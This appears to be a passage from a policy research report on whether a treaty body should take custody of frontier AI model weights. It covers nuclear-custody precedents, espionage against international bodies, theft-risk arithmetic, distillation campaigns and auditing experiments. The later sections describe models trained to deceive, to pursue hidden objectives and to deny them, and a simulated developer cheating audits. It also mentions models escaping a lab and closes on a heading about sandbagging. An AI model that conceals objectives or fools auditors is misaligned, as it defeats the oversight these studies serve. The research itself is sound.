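The United States suggested that Switzerland give the designs to a state entitled to have them and offered Swiss investigators continued access. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, never considered that offer, according to GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet instead ordered all the seized material destroyed, including papers that had nothing to do with weapon design. Minister Pascal Couchepin later said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation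 Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep such documents, and warned that terrorists or an unauthorised state could obtain them, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*.

GPDel judged the destruction disproportionate. The cabinet had waited sixteen months before considering what risk the designs posed, there was no specific threat, and security could have been improved. The order also destroyed ordinary evidence in a criminal case because nobody had separated out the dangerous pages in time.

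The destruction order did not eliminate every copy. On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor came across 39 binders in a locked archive at the prosecutors' own office. The police had copied the file for their own use in 2006 and offered the prosecutors a spare set, which administrative staff accepted without telling the prosecutor in charge. The set went into the archive for lack of space elsewhere, and everyone forgot about it. The order also missed copies that had reached the federal courts through appeals. GPK and GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the parliamentary oversight committees' annual report, concluded that a careful check of who had copied and passed on the papers would have turned up the binders.

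In February 2009 the Swiss cabinet decided that the IAEA should take custody of the most sensitive papers and keep them available to the Swiss courts. An IAEA expert came to Switzerland in March and sorted the documents, but on 10 June the Agency refused to take them. It advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not in principle possess such designs, although its purpose in acquiring them mattered. The Agency also advised Switzerland to restrict access to people who strictly needed it, and said that destroying the papers would be safest once the criminal case no longer required them.

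The refusal did not surprise GPK and GPDel, since the Agency had hinted in 2006 that keeping the designs was not its job. They also pointed out that a custodian would have been responsible for giving the Swiss courts access. It would have had to decide which judges, lawyers and defendants could see instructions for building a bomb, in a country where it had no judicial authority. A treaty body holding model weights could face the same demand for access if a developer challenged its findings in court.

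The IAEA was unwilling to take the designs, so only the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could lawfully do so, according to the justice ministry's announcement, *Affaire Tinner* (DFJP, 2009). The cabinet again decided to destroy the designs, citing security and national sovereignty. It planned to replace the 103 most dangerous pages with sheets describing what each had contained. Judges, defendants and lawyers could read the remaining papers, which dealt with uranium enrichment, and take notes by hand but not make copies.

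An IAEA expert compared the replacement sheets with the originals in July and confirmed that the descriptions were correct. The arrangement resembles a report of agreed findings, in which a trusted reader describes a secret document so that others don't have to see it. The Federal Criminal Court still wanted the originals kept until the end of the case, because the descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial. On 9 July an investigating judge went to the federal police with officers from the canton of Bern to seize the files, but couldn't reach them and took away a safe that might have contained the keys.

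The parliamentary committee sided with the court. In Swissinfo's *Planned shredding of nuclear papers “illegal”*, one of its members said there was "no international obligation to destroy the documents." The committee reported that the IAEA considered Switzerland capable of storing them safely. There were 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates, and the committee thought a sovereign state should be able to look after fewer than a hundred. The cabinet offered to delay the destruction, and the pages survived until the Tinners' convictions were final. The Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner*, a dated list of the official documents, includes the announcement of their destruction on 26 March 2013, more than five years after the first order to destroy everything.

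### The UN's files on Iraq

United Nations inspectors took custody of weapons information on a large scale after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it complied. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999. The two bodies accumulated Iraqi records, inspection reports, lists of foreign suppliers and intelligence that governments had given them in confidence.

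Because inspectors kept these files, they could compare each new Iraqi account with earlier ones, which isolated visits would not have allowed. In August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq handed over a huge cache of documents from a farm near Baghdad, which helped expose the gaps in years of declarations. A treaty body that kept old models could make similar comparisons, although many of them could also be made using a developer's sealed copies and saved hashes.

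The inspectors also had to decide which governments could read which files. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of roughly 12,000 pages, some of which could have helped a country build weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, received the full text, while the ten elected members received a version from which the inspectors had removed the sensitive parts. The elected members therefore had less evidence for judging whether Iraq was complying.

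In resolution 1762, the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 and asked the Secretary-General to keep the agency's sensitive information under strict control. Responsibility for the archive passed to officials who had not been inspectors. That August, staff packing up UNMOVIC's New York office found sealed containers of chemicals. An inventory suggested that inspectors had brought them from an Iraqi chemical weapons site in 1996 and that one might contain phosgene, a poison gas. They should have gone to a laboratory, but had sat in the office for about eleven years. Tests reportedly showed that the suspect liquid was a harmless solvent, but it is worrying that UNMOVIC did not know this when it found the containers.

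### Were states readier to hand over materials than designs?

Comparing who held each item with who owned it and who could use it gives only weak support for the idea that they were.

| Case | Who kept it | Who owned it | Who could use or read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material under the Baruch Plan | The Authority, if states had agreed | The Authority | The Authority and its licensees |
| Excess material under the IAEA Statute | States and their operators | The same | The same |
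| Fissile material in Euratom | Operators | Euratom | Operators |
| Fuel bank | A plant in Kazakhstan | The IAEA | Eligible buyers, after a sale |
| Smallpox virus | Two national laboratories | In practice, the two governments | Researchers with approved projects |
| Libyan designs | The United States, under IAEA seal | Unclear after Libya gave them up | IAEA examiners and probably some US officials |
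| Tinner designs | The Swiss government | Seized as evidence | A few officials and IAEA experts |
| Iraq files | The United Nations | Iraq, the UN and states that supplied information | Authorised UN staff |

Governments proposed international custody of materials more often than custody of weapon designs, and they wrote it into treaties, but they rarely handed over anything dangerous. The IAEA fuel bank holds commercial uranium that is unsuitable for weapons. No state appears to have deposited plutonium under the deposit clause in the IAEA's statute. Euratom owns fissile material but leaves it where it was.

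Libya offers the best comparison because it gave up both materials and designs within a few months. The Arms Control Association reported that about 13 kilograms of uranium fuel enriched to 80% went to Russia, which had originally supplied it. The designs went to the United States. Although only the designs could be copied, each item went to a country that already had nuclear weapons, while the IAEA checked or sealed it.

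In the Swiss case, contrary to the expected pattern, a government wanted to give weapon designs to an international body, and the body refused. The inspectors in Iraq did hold sensitive documents, but under Security Council orders that Iraq had accepted after losing a war. Across the eight cases, where an item went seems to have depended more on how dangerous it was than on whether it was a material or a document. The most dangerous items stayed with, or went to, states that already had something similar. However, these are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dictated some of the outcomes.

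### How far the comparison carries to weights

A weapon design is only part of what is needed to build a weapon. The IAEA concluded that Libya lacked the capability to make nuclear weapon components even with the drawings, and its expert noted that the Swiss pages did not contain all the knowledge needed for a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can rent the computers to run it. This makes weights more like the smallpox virus, which is also immediately usable and easy to multiply, than like a blueprint. Governments left the virus in national laboratories and sent international inspectors to visit them.

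Model weights are harder for a reviewer to take away than weapon designs, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, and copying them by hand at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years. A physicist who reads a bomb design for an afternoon may remember the important ideas, so the Swiss rule allowing handwritten notes still carried some risk. Someone reviewing a model could still remember trade secrets about how the developer built it, but strict control of computers and storage devices can prevent them from leaving with the weights. The case for on-site review over custody is therefore stronger for weights than it was for paper designs.

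The owners' motives differ too. Libya wanted to be rid of its designs, and Switzerland had no lawful long-term use for the Tinners' papers. An AI developer earns money from its weights and would lose some of their value if a rival obtained them. The Libyan arrangement is therefore a better precedent for a model that a treaty has banned than for one in commercial use. Even for a banned model, it would require a keeper that other states trusted. Nuclear negotiators could rely on five states that already had the bomb and the legal right to keep it. Under an AI treaty, the states with comparable models would be the main rivals of the state giving up its weights.

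*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago can understate how much world politics has changed. States now often prefer to extend existing institutions or sign non-binding agreements. The Baruch Plan, with its world authority and limits on the veto, would probably be even harder to negotiate today than it was in 1946.

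Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts arms control as a guide to verification methods but doubts that it shows whether AI rivals will want restraint. Any access that reassures one side may also reveal exploitable secrets about the other. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Governments that could not agree on four more inspections a year would probably not have given an international body their weapon designs, and a readable copy of a model's weights reveals far more than an inspection.

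## Security records: how an extra copy changes the risk of theft

How much an extra copy of a model raises the risk of theft depends on how the treaty body's security compares with the developer's. Nobody has run a vault for frontier models, but several international bodies have spent years trying to keep secrets from governments that wanted them.

### International bodies as targets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later they parked a rented car in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna in the boot pointed at the building. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The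 Hague*, the equipment could break into the OPCW's wifi and intercept its users' log-in details. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation that afternoon, when the equipment was already running, and escorted the men out of the country. Russia called the visit a routine trip.

The host country, not the OPCW, stopped the hack. Dutch officers noticed the four men on 11 April and worked out their purpose partly from a foreign partner's intelligence. A vault for model weights would depend on its host in the same way. The GRU officers also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops contained research on a laboratory in Spiez that does chemical weapons analysis for the OPCW. If a treaty body sent models to outside laboratories, those laboratories would become targets too.

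In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA told member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents (NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the incident went back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). Iran called the accusation slanderous and unsubstantiated (Middle East Online, *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*).

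The papers included questions that inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Iran could have used them to prepare its answers, much as an AI developer could use a treaty body's secret tests to train its next model to pass. The body would have to protect its tests whether or not it held any weights, so this danger counts against all four arrangements. If the body took custody of models, an intruder could steal those too.

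The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and keeps evidence that some governments would like to see. It detected an intrusion in September 2023. Five weeks later, the ICC (2023) called it a "targeted and sophisticated attack with the objective of espionage". It could not say who was responsible, and promised to contact anyone whose data had been compromised. If a treaty body holding model weights had a similar intrusion, it would have to tell the developer that its model might have been stolen.

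The court also disclosed that it had nearly taken on a hostile intelligence officer as an intern. The officer was a Russian spy posing as a Brazilian, according to *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt*. In June 2025 the ICC (2025) announced a second sophisticated, targeted incident, which it said it had contained.

These cases can't be used to estimate a rate of theft, because nobody outside knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed. They also mostly concern documents and office networks, which staff need for everyday work, whereas a vault could have no internet connection. But they are good evidence about who the attackers would be. Russia belonged to the OPCW when its officers tried to hack the organization's network from a car parked outside, and Iran belongs to the IAEA. An AI treaty body's members would probably include the governments with most to gain from a rival's weights.

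### Who pays for a leak

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the inspectorate, the OPCW, "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. The director-general must punish the person responsible and, in serious cases, may waive their immunity from legal action. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation, but none of these measures compensates a company for a lost secret.

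A different treaty could make its members pay compensation for a theft, though this would not recover the weights. The amounts would also be hard to cover. A leading AI developer could lose billions from the theft of one model, while the OPCW runs on less than €100 million a year.

The same annex limits how much inspectors could leak. They may ask only for the information they need, and must remove as little confidential material from a plant as they can. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant may be kept locked up there, which is similar to keeping a sealed copy of a model on its developer's premises. Chemical companies could probably accept the liability rule because inspectors took so little away. A treaty body that adopted the rule but took complete copies of the weights would be asking developers to accept a much larger risk on the same terms.

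### How well developers guard their weights

Developers' own security isn't excellent. If it were, a vault would almost certainly be the weak point. The usual yardstick for security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting weights from different kinds of attacker. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

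*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) briefly defines the levels. Level 1 will probably stop amateurs, and level 2 most professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state agencies. The paper defines level 5 more cautiously, as security that someone could plausibly claim would stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

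In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads an industry group trying to make level 5 possible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary by Attack Surface AI, puts frontier companies broadly at level 3. Both estimates come from outsiders, and no company has published an audit that would establish its level.

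The companies don't promise much more in their own policies. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods, according to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. Google DeepMind's framework recommended security close to level 4 once AI systems do almost all AI research without people. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, objected that this was only a recommendation and had no details.

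The gap between levels 3 and 5 is very wide. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the attackers at the top level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists for *AI Security Priorities* and concluded that no single company can address such threats. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, but it is hard to see how a company could match that budget alone, and a treaty body with an inspectorate's usual funding certainly could not.

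Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no documented theft of frontier weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. This is mildly reassuring, but a careful thief would leave the original in place, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet.

Other secrets have leaked. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Attack Surface AI traces the breach to a contractor's legitimate access. The group could use the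 model, which is less serious than having its weights.

Weights have also leaked through legitimate recipients rather than break-ins at the developer. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. These losses were small compared with the loss of a frontier model, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence about the risk of extra copies.

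### Could a vault be safer than the developer?

A treaty body's vault could quite possibly be more secure than the developer's own systems. A developer has to serve customers and let its researchers work with its models, and Thiergart noted in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. A vault would have no customers and could manage with a few dozen staff. Thiergart's main advice for reaching level 5 is to make systems radically simpler, and it was still an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at that level. A body that ran a model for a few weeks a year would find it much easier to work at level 5.

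If a vault's only outgoing data line carried one kilobyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take almost 32 years to leave through it. A busy commercial service could not run on a line that slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* therefore proposes checking a service's answers for smuggled data, to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

But a vault that runs models needs the software and a description of each model's design as well as the weights. Thiergart notes that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to protect than the weights. Sending out a 100-kilobyte file over that same low-bandwidth connection would take less than two minutes.

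The other difficulty is staffing, because an international body recruits from many countries, including rivals of the developer's home state. The OPCW's annex gives a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about that state. This leaves time to object, but it would not necessarily expose a spy with a good cover story, like the court's intended intern. The vault would also have to keep the models from escaping. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI failed to do this.

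### A worked example

The following probabilities are invented, since no one has the data to estimate real ones. Let *d* be the chance that a thief takes a model from its developer in a given year, and *v* the chance that a thief takes it from the vault. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the model under additional custody is

1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *v*) = *d* + *v* − *dv*.

With both at 5%, this comes to 5% + 5% − 0.25%, or 9.75%. The extra copy has almost doubled the risk.

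Now suppose five developers each have one model, the vault holds readable copies of all five, and anyone who breaks into the vault gets all five models.

| Annual chance of losing | No vault | Additional custody | Sole custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular model | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| At least one of the five | 22.6% | 26.5% | 5% |
| All five | About 3 in 10 million | About 5% | 5% |

With a vault, a thief who wants all five models has to succeed only once. Without one, the thief has to succeed five times, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003. The chance of losing all five is the most alarming number in the table, but whether it is the most important depends on the harm. If the models have similar abilities, the first theft probably causes most of the damage to public safety, because a terrorist group with one of them gains little from the other four. The vault raises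 the chance of losing at least one model only from 22.6% to 26.5%. For the developers, and for governments worried about a rival catching up, losing all five at once would be far worse than losing one.

Under additional custody, better security at the vault reduces the total risk, but never below the risk from the developer's own copy. If *v* is cut to 1%, the risk to one model is 5.95%, still higher than the 5% with no vault. Under sole custody, only the vault's risk remains, so the same *v* lowers the risk to that model from 5% to 1%. A vault less secure than the developer would raise it.

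That favourable result holds only if the developer has deleted all its copies. If it secretly keeps one with the same security as before, the risk is the same as under additional custody, but the treaty body will believe it is much lower.

### If the attacks are not independent

Real attacks would often be correlated. The developers and the vault might all use the same chips and software, so one newly discovered flaw could expose every site. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of such a flaw, and that separate break-ins bring each site's total risk to 5%. Keeping a copy in the vault then raises the risk to one model from 5% to about 7.9%. This is a smaller increase than if attacks were independent, because some thieves who steal the vault's copy would have stolen the developer's anyway. The chance of losing all five models rises from about 2% to 5%. If a breach at one site always meant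 a breach at every site, the vault would add nothing to either risk.

If the sites' security failures are correlated, custody looks better only because the risk of theft was already higher without it. The effect also depends on which flaw the sites share. A vault with different hardware, different software and no network connection would be less exposed to a flaw that compromised the developers, but its own weaknesses would then add their full risk to the total.

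Attackers also choose their targets, and an intelligence service that can mount only one top-priority operation against AI models has a reason to aim it at the vault, which holds five of them. Choosing the vault may mean leaving the developers alone that year, so *d* would fall a little and *v* would rise, perhaps by a lot. Giving the vault the same 5% as a developer therefore understates its risk unless its defences are much stronger. Keeping each model on separate machines under a separate key would reduce what an attacker could gain from one break-in.

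### Does theft matter if capabilities leak anyway?

One objection to this way of counting is that rivals already get much of what they want without stealing weights. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about it, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

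According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and spread out their requests so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. Just Security reported that Anthropic had earlier counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which three of the companies used for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach.

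China rejects the charge. Its embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. The companies whose models were copied have provided good evidence of the general practice, but the advisory is weaker evidence of exactly who took what and when.

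If the advisory is right that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, a rival can begin copying a leading model's abilities within months of its release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also only some months behind the best closed models. It is therefore unclear how much a thief would gain by stealing a treaty body's copy of the weights.

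An extra copy of a model whose weights are already public adds no risk of theft. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. A treaty body could keep such a model on an ordinary office computer. An extra copy also adds little risk for older commercial models that open ones have overtaken.

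Distilling a current commercial model produces an imitation, which may be much weaker than the original at tasks the imitator didn't sample. According to Axios, White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, needs no further access to the developer's service, and can train away the model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would lack a legitimate developer's legal and commercial reasons for caution.

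The objection fails for models that a developer has never released, because outsiders cannot query them and so cannot distil them. These may also be the models a thief most wants. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses partly on a company close to fully automating AI research, for which using a model internally could be worth more than selling access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would struggle to profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing power to compete with OpenAI on price. The possible exception is an unusually efficient model that the public could not already use.

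### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A model becomes less sensitive as others catch up, so how long a vault holds it while it is still sensitive matters as much as the annual risk of theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that open-weight models match a new frontier model after nine months and that the vault's risk of theft is 5% a year. A copy deposited on the first day has a 3.8% chance of being stolen before open-weight models catch up. If the body waits six months before taking the copy, only three sensitive months remain and the chance drops to 1.3%.

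If a treaty body waited before taking a copy of a new model, the copy would be useless for deciding whether the model is safe to deploy. The delay would do much less harm to retesting old models, which is the best argument for custody. To examine a 2027 model in 2029, the body could take the copy in 2028 and check it against a hash recorded in 2027 to detect any substitution. It would have to rely on the developer not to delete the model in the meantime.

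A model's weights may remain somewhat sensitive even after better models overtake it. A developer may reuse the same design and training methods for several generations of models, so an old copy could reveal current trade secrets. Someone with the weights can also search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, and some of those inputs may work on its successors.

The treaty itself could also slow the decay. Nine months is a plausible lag when everyone is racing to catch up and some developers publish what they build. An agreement that capped capabilities, or stopped companies from publishing weights above some threshold, would remove much of the competition that makes old models obsolete. A model that governments banned in 2027 might still be more dangerous in 2032 than anything available to the public. If the vault holding it had a 5% annual risk of theft, the chance that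 it had been stolen by then would be about 23%.

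## Experiments on access: what auditors find with and without a model's internals

Custody would be worth its extra risk of theft only if reviewers who held a model's weights found things that other reviewers missed. Nobody has tested that directly. Since 2025, though, researchers have run several experiments on auditors with different degrees of access, and these give some idea of what a reviewer gains from looking inside a model.

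### Looking inside a model without holding it

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish full white-box access from "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. A developer would regard the two very differently. With de facto access, evaluators might send analysis code to the developer's machines and get back the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as it processes a prompt. Many tests require even less access. Tlaie and Farrell think evaluators could look for hidden triggers, or compare a model's safety before and after extra training, with only partial access to its internals.

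*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and control over filters | Minimal, such as which topics the training data left out | At least 20 business days |
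| AL2, grey-box | Also the probabilities of the words the model chose, and extra training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also all activations and gradients, and training towards any goal the evaluator sets | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

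Gradients measure how much a model's output would shift if its inputs or weights changed slightly. Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels to help clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term.

Even the highest level of access does not require custody of the weights. A developer can provide it through an interface or on its own premises while the weights stay on its servers. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

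Someone who collects enough of a model's activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and in extreme cases perhaps its weights, without being given a copy. A developer that allows deep inspection therefore still has to limit how much data inspectors can take off-site.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of more access with that of more queries or more computing power. Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to carry out one particular audit. They varied how many of the audited model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

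One task was to estimate a fairness gap in 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no. Write *f*(*x*) for a classifier's answer on a record *x*, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and *A* for the group the record belongs to. The gap is

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|,

which is the difference between the shares of the two groups that get a yes. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Opening up the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

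That makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the answers, and an auditor who can already see answers mainly needs more of them. The same should be true of a treaty rule that caps the score on a fixed test.

Access was decisive when the developer cheated. In this task, the auditor asked one of 1,500 small classifiers about an input, and the simulated developer sometimes reported the response to a different input, chosen so that the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

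A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had, because a yes looks the same whichever input produced it. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average across all query and parameter budgets by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer then raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, to about 0.69. That average includes nearly useless probes trained on a single query per model. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers have lost. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little, and bigger probes rarely helped.

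This cheat works only if the developer runs the queries, and it is different from showing inspectors the wrong model. Reviewers who typed in the question themselves, on a machine they had checked, would not face it. The result therefore supports giving reviewers control of the test at least as much as showing them the internals. The simulated developer also cheated rather naively, passing on genuine internal readings for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that catching forged readings would take a more sophisticated probe and many samples. The models tested were toy classifiers with five input numbers and three hidden layers.

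### Detecting lies, familiar and unfamiliar

For their remaining task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Separate instructions, which the probe could not see, told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe read the question and the reply and had to pick out the lies. These are its AUROC scores, averaged over the four models, for the largest probe:

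| What the probe saw | After training on 100 transcripts | After training on 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Nearly all the benefit of access to a model's internals came from one hidden layer. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to that layer did better than one trained on 3,000 without access to any hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the average score. With the same number of transcripts, a probe trained on the text alone scored 0.925 on Gemma but 0.798 on Mistral, so an access rule that suited one model could be wrong for another.

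The probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on three other kinds of lies. With 3,000 transcripts and every layer visible, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Each cell below gives the score from the text alone, then the score with all the layers. A dash means there was no data for that model.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
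| Giving a would-be attacker a wrong answer | 0.411, 0.492 | 0.455, 0.471 | 0.530, 0.743 | – |
| Telling a would-be attacker it doesn't know | 0.539, 0.559 | 0.405, 0.678 | 0.628, 0.870 | – |
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.725, 0.806 | – | – | 0.654, 0.793 |

Access to every layer still gave better results than the text alone, sometimes much better. But for wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did best with only text and word probabilities (0.570 and 0.558), and dropped to roughly chance when given all the hidden layers. Qwen's 0.870 is also less impressive than it looks, because the score fell to 0.624 when Goyal and colleagues compared only replies that denied knowledge, some of which were honest. The probe had probably learned largely to tell a denial from an admission.

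When probes with access to hidden layers were trained on more transcripts, their average score on unfamiliar lies fell slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that these probes were fitted too closely to the lies in their training data. All of those lies followed an order to deceive, and the hidden layers may contain traces of the order. The experiment is good evidence that internals help an auditor who has labelled examples of the kind of lie in question, but little evidence that they expose deception nobody has thought to label, which is where a treaty body would most need help.

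Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access, queries and computing power together, trading more of one for less of another. That looks workable for rules about outputs. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect some problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), to be very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

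### Searching for a hidden objective

A 2025 auditing game came closer to testing for the hardest thing a treaty body might want to detect, a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to admit that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an interface.

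The losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, and the other teams had both, so the game cannot separate the effects of the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. A custodian that received only the finished model might therefore be missing what helped the auditors most.

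Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model, use one additional tool, and make ten guesses at the behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. These tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, for example by supplying the first words of the tested model's reply and letting it continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse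 with these internal tools than with chat alone.

Results varied a good deal from case to case. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language exposed it in 14, and two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15 each. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

These results may understate the value of access to internals, because the agent often didn't use good evidence it had. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor might do better. The results may also overstate that value, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer internal traces than a behaviour that emerges on its own. The best black-box tools require the auditor to write the start of the model's reply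 or remove the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A treaty could require developers to provide this access without handing over any weights.

### Models that underperform on purpose

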